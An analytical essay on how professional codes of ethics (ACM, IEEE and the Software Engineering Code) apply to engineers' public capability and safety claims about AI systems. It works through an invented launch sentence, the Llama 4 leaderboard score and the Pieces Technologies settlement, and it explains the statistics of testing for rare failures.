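# Do Professional Codes of Ethics Bind Engineers on AI Capability and Safety Claims?

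## What are these codes, and whom do they address?

A professional code of ethics sets out how people in an occupation should conduct their work. Three such codes bear on the engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for people who work in computing, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a larger engineering society, each have a general code for their members. ACM and IEEE's computing branch, the IEEE Computer Society, share a third code, specific to software, which covers in some detail how engineers should test their products and describe them to the public.

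Those duties become practical when a company launches a product. Suppose a machine-learning engineer who helped test a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, receives a draft of its release announcement. The draft has blanks for the scores on several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and calls the model reliable enough for use in doctors' offices. The engineer has to fill in the scores and approve the wording by the end of the day. The best score came from one run out of four, and the team tried medical questions only in English. Nothing in the draft is plainly false, and the engineer did not write it.

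A deployment claim is a public statement that supports the release or sale of an AI system. Capability claims are deployment claims about what the system can do, and safety claims are those about how unlikely it is to cause harm or how well its developer controls the risks. These claims appear most visibly in launch posts, but also in benchmark tables, which compare a model's scores with those of its rivals. Someone technical has usually chosen the rivals, the settings and the number of attempts. Many safety claims appear in the system card, where a developer reports a model's tests, limits and risks at release, and engineers may draft the text themselves. Demonstration videos make claims by implication, because viewers who see a task succeed once tend to assume that it usually does. Sales copy condenses the same material for buyers. Companies may also repeat some of it to investors in securities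 filings, and the engineer who ran the tests may never see the resulting sentence based on them.

### The three codes

The Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice (the SE Code) is the most detailed of the three on testing and public claims. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society produced it as part of an effort, begun in 1993, to organise software development into a profession. Gotterbarn, who chaired the joint task force that wrote it, gives the chronology in *How the New Software Engineering Code of Ethics Affects You* (1999). The first draft dates from December 1996. Members of both organisations received a third draft with a ballot in November 1997, and version 5.2 passed a legal review in 1998. ACM approved that version in November 1998 and the Computer Society in December.

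Other documents make the date less clear. The copyright notice is from 1999. The abstract of a journal reprint, *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* (Gotterbarn, Miller and colleagues, 2001), gives 2000. In a press release, IEEE Computer Society (2016) described the same version 5.2 as "recently approved", which could make readers think there is a newer edition, although there isn't one.

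The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (the ACM Code) is a separate document in ACM's list of policies. The ACM Council adopted the current text on 22 June 2018 (ACM, 2018), replacing a 1992 version. The code has 25 principles, each followed by at least a paragraph of guidance, in four sections: general ethics, professional responsibilities, leadership, and compliance. It covers all kinds of computing work, including software engineering.

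Even people who take the codes seriously mix them up. Lee (2026), in *On applying ethics to the LLMs and coding assistants situation*, applies the ACM Code to language models but credits it jointly to ACM, IEEE and the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP). Crediting IFIP has some basis, since the chair of ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE), which interprets the ACM Code and handles complaints under it, reported that IFIP had adopted the code as its own (Wolf, in *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*). The credit to IEEE probably comes from confusion with the SE Code. The mistake matters because a complaint or argument that relies on one code does not automatically carry over to the other.

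The IEEE Code of Ethics is the shortest of these codes. It has ten commitments under three headings, written in the voice of "We, the members of the IEEE". One is to make honest and realistic claims, and another is to improve public understanding of new technologies, "including intelligent systems".

### Have the societies updated them?

The SE Code has not changed since 1998. The version on the Computer Society's website in 2026 is still 5.2. IEEE dates the latest revisions of its own code to June 2020.

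The status of the ACM Code is less settled. In the annual report for July 2023 to June 2024, Wolf told the ACM Council that COPE's members "stand ready to lead and assist" a Presidential Task Force on the Code of Ethics. The report does not describe the task force's purpose. It lists two continuing projects, each with a $5,000 budget, one exploring how the ACM Code might apply to non-members and the other its role in AI ethics. These topics hint at where the code was under pressure. ACM does not appear to have published any outcome from the task force, or any version of the code later than 2018.

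Other engineering bodies have been quicker to update their codes. The Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code of conduct in April 2026, and ICE (2026) gave the rise of AI as one of the reasons. The computing codes are older, but their age matters less than it seems to. Gotterbarn's task force deliberately left particular techniques out of the SE Code because it expected them to become obsolete almost at once, and the 2018 ACM Code already calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine-learning systems. But the older SE Code gives no guidance on how its general duties apply to a trained model, so engineers have to work that out for themselves.

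### How the SE Code is built

The full text of the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* has a preamble, eight principles and eighty numbered clauses. The principles concern the public, the client and employer, the product, judgment, management, the profession, colleagues, and the engineer's own learning. Clause 3.10, for instance, is the tenth under the third principle, on the product, and requires adequate testing.

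An earlier draft of the code put the product first. According to *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, the announcement in *Communications of the ACM*, the drafters moved the public to the top so that the sequence would match the order in which engineers should weigh their obligations. The preamble also puts concern for the public's health, safety and welfare before loyalty to an employer when the two conflict.

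Reviewers disagreed from the start about how strictly to read the clauses. Gotterbarn describes two camps. One held that people of good character need only a nudge in the right direction, and wanted an inspiring document with little detail. The other wanted precise rights and responsibilities, in some cases with a standard of measurement for each. The drafters wrote a one-page short version for the first camp and the clauses for the second. They also added a warning in the preamble that the clauses are illustrations, that the list is incomplete, and that an engineer should not treat it as the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct in every situation.

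The words "shall, as appropriate" also qualify the clauses under seven of the eight principles. The exception is the principle on the engineer's own learning, which uses "shall continually endeavor to" instead. Read loosely, "as appropriate" could let each engineer decide whether a duty is convenient in the circumstances, which would make the clauses only suggestions. Read more strictly, it could mean that a duty applies whenever its subject comes up in an engineer's work and falls within that engineer's role.

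The drafting history favours the stricter reading. Reviewers had the word "significant" struck from a clause on reporting errors so that no one could claim to have found many errors but no significant ones. The preamble also rules out using single parts of the code to excuse an omission. However, some reviewers objected that they could not "ensure" a proper method on a project unless they managed it, and the phrase "as appropriate" seems a fair answer to them. The engineer with the draft announcement cannot guarantee all of the company's testing, but can vouch for the runs behind the number or decline to do so.

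### Who counts as a software engineer?

The SE Code does not depend on membership of any organisation. Communications of the ACM presented it as unusual because the societies meant it as the code of a profession, whereas other codes belong to an organisation. Two sentences in the preamble define its scope slightly differently. One defines software engineers by their work, as people who contribute, directly or by teaching, to the analysis, specification, design, development, certification, maintenance or testing of software systems. The other goes by how people describe themselves, and places the obligations on "anyone claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer".

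For much of the staff of an AI company, the two tests give different answers.

Most people who work on AI fall within the definition, judging by what they do. A trained model reaches its users as part of a software system, so training it is development. An evaluator who measures how often it fails is testing. Somebody who signs off a release is doing something close to certification. Prompt engineers, who write the standing instructions that steer a model inside a product, are specifying and designing part of that product. They qualify even if they never write conventional code, because the definition doesn't require programming.

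Many people who train models fall outside the software engineering code if judged by job title. They often call themselves researchers or scientists, and may have no wish to be software engineers. A deeper objection is that the drafters had in mind a practice in which one person writes a specification and another builds to it. In clauses 3.07 and 3.08, they assumed that engineers can fully understand the specification and confirm that it meets users' needs. Developers of a language model learn much of what it does by testing it after training. Gotterbarn distinguishes obligations that everyone shares, such as integrity; a higher order of care that all professionals owe to those their work affects; and obligations that arise from the practice of one profession, such as the clause on adequate testing. If machine learning is a different practice, its practitioners might owe honesty and care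 without owing the particular duties of software engineers.

The activity test seems the better guide for anyone whose work goes into a release. The preamble extends the principles to managers, teachers, policy makers and students, and it would be odd for a code to cover a lecturer in software testing but not the person who tests the product. A test by title would also let an employer exempt its staff by renaming their jobs. The argument is weakest for a researcher whose experiments never reach a product, and the objection may well succeed in that case. It probably fails for the engineer filling in benchmark scores. Even if it succeeded, that engineer would still have a duty of honesty, because on Gotterbarn's scheme people have that duty whatever their profession.

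The other two codes define their audiences differently. ACM addresses its code to all computing professionals, including students and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", so it covers researchers and prompt engineers regardless of title. ACM also urges its members to encourage nonmembers to follow the code. The IEEE Code is a pledge by members and applies to few others, although IEEE SA's *Participant Behavior* (2026) extends the code's core principles to everyone who takes part in IEEE SA's technical standards work.

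### Four senses of "bind"

An engineer can belong to a code's intended audience without being bound by it. "Bind" has at least four meanings here, and an engineer can be bound in one sense but not the others.

A code can state a **moral duty**. One objection is that two societies cannot create duties for a person who never joined them. The preamble to the SE Code partly answers this by tracing the obligations to the engineer's humanity, the special care owed to people affected by software, and the nature of the work. On that view, the societies wrote down duties that already existed. This is convincing for honesty, which people recognise as a duty without a code. It is less convincing for the more specialised clauses, where the societies' authority depends on how widely engineers agree with those clauses. Gotterbarn reported a high level of agreement among those who reviewed the drafts, but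 they were people interested enough to respond.

A code can also be a **condition of membership**. ACM expects its members, and the members of its special interest groups, to abide by the ACM Code, and it has a procedure for complaints. The SE Code has more detailed clauses on testing and claims and applies to members and non-members alike. But when ACM describes COPE's authority over complaints, it lists the ACM Code and the harassment policy and does not mention the SE Code.

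Where the state decides who may practise, good conduct can be a condition of a licence, and a board can revoke the licence. Texas had already recognised software engineering as a discipline for engineering licences when Gotterbarn wrote in 1999. Revocation does not threaten engineers who have no licence and don't need one for their job.

Finally, there are **duties that a court will enforce**. Gotterbarn acknowledged that the SE Code initially had "no realistic sanctions" behind it, since nobody has to join a particular society to write software. He expected sanctions only if the code became a generally accepted standard of practice and if society and legislators came to regard a breach as negligence, malpractice or poor workmanship. He also noted that some employers had begun to include the code in the contracts their staff signed. A promise in a contract can in principle have legal force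 whatever the profession thinks of the code.

Two engineers who approve the same misleading sentence in a launch post may therefore face different consequences. One may belong to ACM and the other to no professional society, while neither is licensed or has a contract that mentions a code. Both have the same moral duty not to mislead the public, but only the ACM member could lose their membership for doing so.

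## What does the Code require of a public statement about an AI system?

The duty not to mislead the public appears in three clauses of the SE Code. Clause 1.06 requires engineers to be fair and avoid deception in any statement about software, "particularly public ones". Clause 6.07 requires them to be accurate when they describe the characteristics of software they work on, and to avoid not only false claims but also any that "might reasonably be supposed to be speculative, vacuous, deceptive, misleading, or doubtful". Clause 6.08 makes them responsible for finding, correcting and reporting errors in the software and its associated documents. A system card is plainly an associated document, and it would be hard to exclude a launch post with a table of test results.

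Printings of 6.07 differ slightly. The wording above is from the IEEE Computer Society's website. The version in Communications of the ACM omits "supposed to be", so it covers claims that "might reasonably be speculative". That phrase is awkward and the omission is probably a mistake, but the missing words matter. With them, the test is how a reasonable person would regard the claim, so an engineer's sincere belief in it is no defence.

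The clause doesn't specify how much this reasonable person knows. Someone who has seen only the advertisement may find nothing doubtful in it. The preamble helps somewhat, since it tells engineers to consider how the public would view their decisions "if reasonably well informed". By that standard, a claim should still look fair to a reader who has also seen the test results.

### Stricter than a ban on lying

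Of the five adjectives in 6.07, only "deceptive" comes close to describing a lie, which requires a speaker who thinks the statement is false. The SE Code does not define the other four. In ordinary usage, a speculative claim goes further than its evidence, a doubtful one rests on weak evidence, and a vacuous one has no content that evidence could support or undermine. A misleading claim can be true word for word and still leave readers believing something false. An engineer can therefore breach 6.07 with a true statement, or with one too empty to be true or false.

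The ACM Code forbids less but goes further on disclosure. Principle 1.3 counts "deliberately false or misleading claims" as violations, which probably doesn't cover an honest but careless overstatement. Computing professionals should also fully disclose a system's pertinent capabilities, limitations and potential problems "to the appropriate parties". The earlier ACM code already banned deliberate falsehood and called for disclosure of limitations and problems, and the 2018 revision added capabilities to that list.

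*ACM Code of Ethics*, an article in Communications of the ACM, explains the drafters' thinking on transparency. Some commenters had complained that the draft did not deal with systems that learn. The drafters did not want to name particular technologies, so they wrote transparency into the guidance on honesty, in terms broad enough to cover "technologies that are opaque even to their developers". An engineer can disclose that a model fails on certain questions even without being able to explain why.

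Principle 2.5 of the ACM Code suggests that the readers of a launch post are "appropriate parties", because it includes users and the public among the people to whom professionals owe objective and credible evaluations. If a claim is public, an important caveat to it should probably be public too, not kept in an internal memo.

In one clause of the IEEE Code, members agree to accept honest criticism, to correct their errors, and to be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data". The word "realistic" extends the requirement to unrealistic claims that a member sincerely believes, which a ban on deliberate falsehood would not cover.

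### A launch sentence, phrase by phrase

Suppose the announcement that awaits the engineer's approval contains this sentence about an invented model:

> Larkspur is the world's most reliable medical assistant, scoring 91% on clinical questions and giving safe answers 99% of the time.

The team ran a benchmark of English-language, multiple-choice medical exam questions four times. Larkspur scored 91%, 88%, 87% and 86%. Two rival models averaged 85% and 83% under the same settings. To test safety, the team wrote 400 questions like those patients ask, and doctors judged four of the answers dangerous.

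"The world's most reliable medical assistant" violates 6.07. Read as a factual comparison, it is speculative, because it covers every such product in the world and the team compared Larkspur with only two. If it is only praise, with no particular meaning for "reliable", it is vacuous. Vague praise of this kind is often legal, but 6.07 rules it out. The phrase also implies that Larkspur is ready to assist in medicine, which an exam doesn't measure.

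"Scoring 91% on clinical questions" is true of one run, but a reader will take 91% as the score to expect, and the other three runs all scored lower. Leaving them out makes the phrase misleading under 6.07 and unfair under 1.06. It also breaches the ACM Code if the engineer knows about the other runs and omits them to make the system look better. "Clinical questions" is also misleading, though less so, because it suggests cases from a clinic when the questions came from an exam.

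The safety figure looks the most solid, since 396 good answers out of 400 is exactly 99%. The trouble is in "of the time". Those words extend a result on the team's own questions to everything that users might type, including questions in other languages and from people who are trying to make the model misbehave. Nobody has measured that. (How many tests such a figure needs is a separate matter from whether the sentence describes them fairly.)

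A version that passes could read:

> Larkspur averaged 88% over four runs of an English-language, multiple-choice medical exam, against 85% and 83% for the two rival models we tested. We also asked it 400 patient-style questions that we wrote, and doctors judged four of its answers dangerous. We have not tested it with patients or in other languages.

Marketers don't have to launch a product with a paragraph like that. "Larkspur outscored two rivals on an English-language medical exam", with a link to the details, also complies with 6.07. Every statement leaves something out, so the clause would be impossible to obey if each omission were a breach. A sensible reading is that an omission matters when the missing fact would change what a reasonable reader concludes. The three lower scores would change what readers conclude from "91%", but not the conclusion that Larkspur did better than two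 rivals, because even its worst run beat their averages.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard score

Meta made a claim with a similar weakness when it launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the launch text, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta called Llama 4 Maverick "the best multimodal model in its class" (a multimodal model handles images as well as text) and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by the votes of visitors, who type a prompt and choose the better of two anonymous models' answers.

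The 1417 was earned by a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and entered as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", not by the version it released. The tuned version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the released version to the leaderboard. The released version came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

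In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the ranked model to appeal to human voters. Meta told a journalist that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* called the reply somewhat evasive, but noted in Meta's favour that the leaderboard had no specific rule against customised versions and that the model's name included "Experimental".

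Meta can therefore say in its defence that the launch text mentioned an experimental chat version, and that this version did score 1417. That might satisfy a ban on lying, but it probably doesn't satisfy 6.07, because the score appeared in a list of Maverick's merits, where most readers would credit it to the model they could download. "Experimental" usually suggests something less finished than the product, so few people would guess that the product itself would rank far lower. Meta could have removed the problem by adding a sentence stating that the released model was different and had no ranking yet.

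Whether anyone breached the ACM Code depends on intent. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If that is accurate, the team chose the models deliberately. LeCun was on poor terms with the company's AI leadership and about to start his own company, so there is reason to treat his account with some caution. But it fits what LMArena had already made public about the leaderboard score.

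The tuned version was also one of many variants that Meta tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site had an undisclosed policy of letting a few providers test several variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before the Llama 4 release. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also used private testing extensively.

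Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and their scores vary only by luck, following a bell curve. On average, the highest score will be about two standard deviations (a common measure of how widely scores scatter) above the variants' true level. With four variants, it will be about one. Real variants differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead may be genuine, but a reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much.

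Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the same leaderboard, and that they began the study because they thought Cohere's model was appearing in too few comparisons. They also acknowledged that the site may have drifted into its policies through concessions to large providers. They mainly recommended publishing every score permanently and capping the number of private variants, for example at three at a time.

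An engineer who answers that the leaderboard allowed all of this has a reasonable defence against a charge of breaking its rules, but not much of one under 1.06 and 6.07, which concern what the engineer tells the public. The statement "Our best of 27 private variants scored 1417" would have been accurate under either set of rules.

### Correcting a claim after release

Even careful engineers publish errors, and 6.08 covers what they should do next. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI added a notice to each explaining the gap and revised 14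 other manuscripts, mostly to repair proofs or correct and clarify statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised by the error and expected people to find more.

This is close to what 6.08 calls for. OpenAI corrected the errors quickly and reported them where readers of the manuscripts would look. It had also prepared for errors in advance. Its release announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentioned a protocol for revising papers. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that the repository carried a warning that results without a computer-checkable proof might contain errors.

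The withdrawals also do not suggest that the original release breached 6.07. Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that such repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. If every later correction counted as proof of an earlier breach, engineers would have a reason to keep quiet about their mistakes.

About two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on problems that, in its original wording, had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians objected that two of the most exciting results relied on ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and OpenAI reworded the claim, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One critic, Francesco Fournier-Facio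 of the University of Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed a "big PR machine" that wanted to sound impressive.

The claim about the problem's history was meant to convey how capable the model was, though strictly it did not describe the characteristics of software. Clause 1.06 applies in any case because it covers all statements concerning software. Clause 6.08 calls for errors to be reported as well as corrected. A company that rewords a web page without telling anyone has corrected the error but not reported it, and people who read the old version will go on repeating the mistake.

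The August announcement also didn't say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve, as Willison (2026) noticed. Ten successes in ten attempts would be a very different achievement from ten in a thousand, and the announcement was consistent with either. In October OpenAI reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the attempts. The claim "our model solved 372 open problems" would therefore have been false. Claiming 234 would have been true, but less informative than giving the number of attempts as well. Leech and colleagues knew all these figures and still called the success rate "insanely impressive", so OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much by publishing them.

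### When danger is the selling point

Engineers can also mislead the public by exaggerating how dangerous a system is. A developer that calls its model too dangerous for general release is also advertising the model's power, and some customers and investors will notice mainly the claim of power. Clause 6.07 applies to unflattering claims too, because the capacity to do harm is a characteristic of software, and a claim about it based on thin evidence is speculative.

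This is in some tension with the duty to warn. Clause 1.04 requires engineers to disclose any actual or potential danger that they "reasonably believe" to be associated with their software, which is a much lower standard than proof. The ACM Code also obliges professionals to report signs of risk, although its guidance adds that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful".

An engineer can usually satisfy both duties by reporting what happened in testing and saying which conclusions are speculative. If a model broke into an undefended practice network in three trials out of ten, the engineer can fairly warn people of that, but the result alone doesn't support a claim that the model could shut down a country's banks. Clause 1.04 refers to "appropriate persons or authorities", so an engineer can take an early, uncertain concern to a security agency long before it belongs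 in a launch post. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the preamble's priority on public safety favours warning people.

A warning can be good publicity and still be accurate. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had used its Claude model Mythos Preview to discover weaknesses in cryptography. When OpenAI published its ten mathematical results a few days later, Willison wrote that it was now "OpenAI's turn to flex", implying that the security finding had also been a show of strength. It may have been, but 6.07 is about accuracy, and a commercial motive does not make a finding false. Willison also recorded that the work cost $100,000 in computing charges and that the instructions to the model specified "genuinely hard findings". Those details make the warning less alarming and help readers judge the danger, because they show that the weaknesses took money and persistence to find.

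Claims of danger are hardest to judge when the developer keeps the evidence to itself. Gotterbarn and Wolf (2020), in *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil*, mocked vendors who assure the public that a product passed its tests "with flying colors" and then refuse to show the tests because the system is proprietary. Their examples were assurances that voting machines, avionics and cars worked, but the same complaint applies to a company that announces an alarming ability and lets nobody examine it. Secrecy can be justified, since details of a working attack would help attackers, but the company can still give an independent tester access and let the tester describe the results in general terms. Without a check of this kind, a well-informed reader has good reason to doubt the claim.

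### Does a ban on speculation forbid forecasts?

AI companies often talk about the future, and much of what they say is speculative in the ordinary sense. If 6.07 prohibited all such speculation, engineers could not discuss what next year's models might do or which risks to prepare for, and the public would be worse off.

Clause 6.07 governs only statements about the characteristics of software on which engineers work. It applies to a claim such as "This model can manage a company's accounts", but not to a forecast such as "Models may be able to manage a company's accounts within two years", which does not describe a characteristic of any existing software. Other clauses show that the drafters expected engineers to make predictions. Clause 3.09 requires realistic quantitative estimates of cost, scheduling, quality and outcomes, along with "an uncertainty assessment of these estimates". The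 IEEE Code also allows estimates that are realistic and based on available data.

So an engineer may forecast, but should present the forecast as one and give some idea of how uncertain it is. OpenAI took similar care with a present result in February 2026, when it published its model's answers to First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) called the answers "proof attempts" and explained that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". That label was accurate, where "proofs" would have been speculative, and it let OpenAI publish interesting work before anyone knew whether it was right.

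Some statements are harder to classify as either forecasts or product claims. A company may tell customers that its product "will transform" their business, which is worded as a forecast but serves as a product claim. Safety claims raise a similar difficulty, since "this model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon" describes a present product but depends on what users will do with it. Clause 1.06 is the better guide in these cases because it covers all statements about software, whatever their tense. An engineer who makes a forecast without believing it, or who withholds test results that count against it, is not being fair to the audience.

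### Are the clauses too loose to apply?

The opposite complaint is that 6.07 forbids nothing specific. Its adjectives are open to interpretation, it is introduced by the words "shall, as appropriate", and according to the preamble, the SE Code is "not a simple ethical algorithm". A company wanting to publish the original Larkspur sentence could argue that some enthusiasm is appropriate in an advertisement.

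That argument works only if "as appropriate" can excuse an inaccurate statement, and the preamble rules out using single parts of the SE Code to justify errors. The phrase makes more sense as recognizing that duties can conflict. Engineers also have to keep their employer's secrets and avoid helping attackers. Either duty can justify leaving a detail out of a launch post, but not publishing a misleading number. The ACM Code drew a similar complaint about its frequent use of "should", and its drafters replied in Communications of the ACM that if professionals "must" follow two principles that conflict, they will violate the code whatever they do, even when their choice is justified.

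The preamble's other caveats do not help the company much either. One is that the clauses do not settle every situation, but they still settle many. Another is that the list of clauses is incomplete, so an engineer can't defend a new way of misleading people, such as ranking one model and releasing another, by saying that no clause mentions it.

The complaint is right about borderline cases. Two conscientious engineers could disagree about whether "our most capable model" is vacuous, or whether a footnote keeps a headline from misleading. Nothing in the three codes would settle the argument, and a disciplinary panel might hesitate to punish either engineer. But vague standards can still have clear applications. Reporting a score that belongs to a different model is misleading on any reasonable view, and so is presenting the best of four scores as typical.

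## How much testing must stand behind a claim?

Doctors judged four of Larkspur's 400 answers dangerous. Reporting those numbers would be accurate, but so would reporting the results of a test with only 40 questions. The engineer therefore can't approve the announcement on accuracy alone. The testing also has to be good enough to support the announcement's claims and to justify letting people start using the product.

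### The testing clauses

Clause 1.03 of the SE Code requires engineers to have "a well-founded belief" before they approve a product that it is safe, does what its specification requires, passes suitable tests, and won't damage the environment or reduce people's privacy or quality of life. An engineer who sincerely believes a model is safe because the previous version caused no trouble does not meet this standard.

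Clause 3.10 requires adequate testing, debugging and review of "software and related documents". That includes a launch post, so someone should check each number in it against the test logs. Clause 3.11 requires the documentation to include "significant problems discovered and solutions adopted", so a team can't drop a failure from the record once it has fixed it. Clause 4.03 requires engineers to be objective about any software they are asked to evaluate. That is hard when their employer is selling the software, but it helps to choose the questions, settings and number of runs before seeing any scores.

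Clause 3.09 calls for an uncertainty assessment with every quantitative estimate, including estimates of "quality, and outcomes". A published error rate is an estimate of quality, so the clause covers it. Because the clause also mentions cost, scheduling and personnel, it could be read more narrowly as a rule about planning. Even on that reading, a figure published without its margin of error could breach 6.07 if the margin is wide enough to make the claim doubtful.

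Under Principle 2.5 of the ACM Code, evaluations should be thorough and include an analysis of possible risks. Its guidance on machine learning goes further than anything in the SE Code. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals should reassess them frequently while the system is in use, or "it should not be deployed". A pre-release test therefore can't support a claim about the safety of such a system indefinitely.

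### What "adequate" can mean

Neither code sets a number of tests, an acceptable failure rate or a confidence level. Clause 3.06 refers engineers to professional standards "when available". Under the ACM code, professionals must ensure that someone develops standards of care where none exist for systems that have become part of society's infrastructure.

Conventional software is easier to test than a language model because it usually has a specification, and a test that passes once will normally pass again. A language model generates text partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, and a tester can only measure how often it fails. Users can also type anything, so no list of test questions will cover every input.

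How much testing is adequate seems to depend mostly on how much harm a failure would do and how strong the claim is. If the tests don't support the wording, the engineer can run more tests or weaken the wording. But weaker wording doesn't help if the tests don't justify releasing the software, because 1.03 concerns the software itself. A company could be completely honest about an almost untested medical assistant, and so comply with 6.07, but its engineers would still breach 1.03 by approving it.

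### Ruling out rare failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers often look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance that at least one failure would have appeared in the test.

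If 400 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.75%. Larkspur's 400 trials included four failures, which raise the bound to about 2.3%. The team observed dangerous answers 1% of the time, but its results are consistent with a rate more than twice as high.

To support a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000 trials with 95% confidence, a team needs about 300,000 trials with no errors. If one error occurs, it needs about 474,000 trials in total. For 99% confidence, it needs about 460,000 trials with no errors, and the codes don't specify which level to use. To have a good chance of passing such a test, a system's actual error rate must be well below the claimed limit. A system that fails once in 100,000 trials on average has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without an error, while one that fails once in a million has a 74% chance.

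The trials must also differ from one another. Larkspur's team could reach 300,000 trials by asking its 400 questions 750 times each, but it would learn almost nothing about any other questions.

Checking the answers is probably the larger part of the work. A doctor who spent two minutes on each of 300,000 answers would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Checkers can also miss errors. If they miss half, finding no errors supports an upper bound on the error rate of only two in 100,000.

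A product's design can also be evidence for a claim about it. If a product copies blood-test results straight from the patient's record and the model never rewrites them, its engineers have good reason to think it won't invent a result. Such an argument can justify a stronger claim than testing alone, but the team should write it down so that others can check it for flaws.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

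Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software uses generative AI to draft clinical summaries inside hospitals' patient records, advertised a failure rate this low. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company put its "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and its "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same number. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes a definition of a hallucination as "an output that is incorrect or misleading".

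Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated, and his office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. Paxton announced a settlement on 18 September 2024.

The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise about future conduct, and it carried no financial penalty. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* reports that Pieces agreed to clearly disclose the definitions of its metrics in its advertising. According to Kelley Drye, an outside auditor could substantiate the figures instead. Pieces must also tell customers how to use its products and how those products might cause harm. The agreement runs for five years, although Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the attorney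 general could rescind it after one.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing, maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and accused the Texas Attorney General's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. That accusation may have some merit, because the release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), opened by describing allegations of false statements, which is stronger than "likely inaccurate". The settlement did not establish the true rate.

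Pieces had plenty of material to test, having recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the advertised rate was per summary, fewer than about 54 of those would contain a severe hallucination. To confirm that, someone competent would have to check several hundred thousand of them against the patients' records.

If "1 per 100,000" referred to sentences rather than summaries, and a typical summary had 20 sentences, about one summary in 5,000 could contain a severe error. A narrow definition of "severe" would lower the rate without making the software better. Pieces said it was developing a system for classifying the risk of hallucinations because the industry didn't have one. That work is useful, but hospitals had no shared scale for interpreting "severe", which is a reason for caution about the original claim.

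Requiring a company to define its metrics is sensible but not enough to meet 3.10, because a clearly defined rate can still come from too few tests.

### Is 82% better than 80%?

Launch posts contain comparisons more often than tiny error rates. Suppose that one model answers 410 of 500 questions correctly and another answers 400 of a separate 500 from the same source. Their scores are 82% and 80%. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is for the difference between these scores:

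√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.025

The lead is two percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.5. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 42% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from roughly −3 to +7 points, so the model with the lower score may well be better. With scores like these, each model would have to answer about 3,000 questions before a two-point lead became hard to explain by chance.

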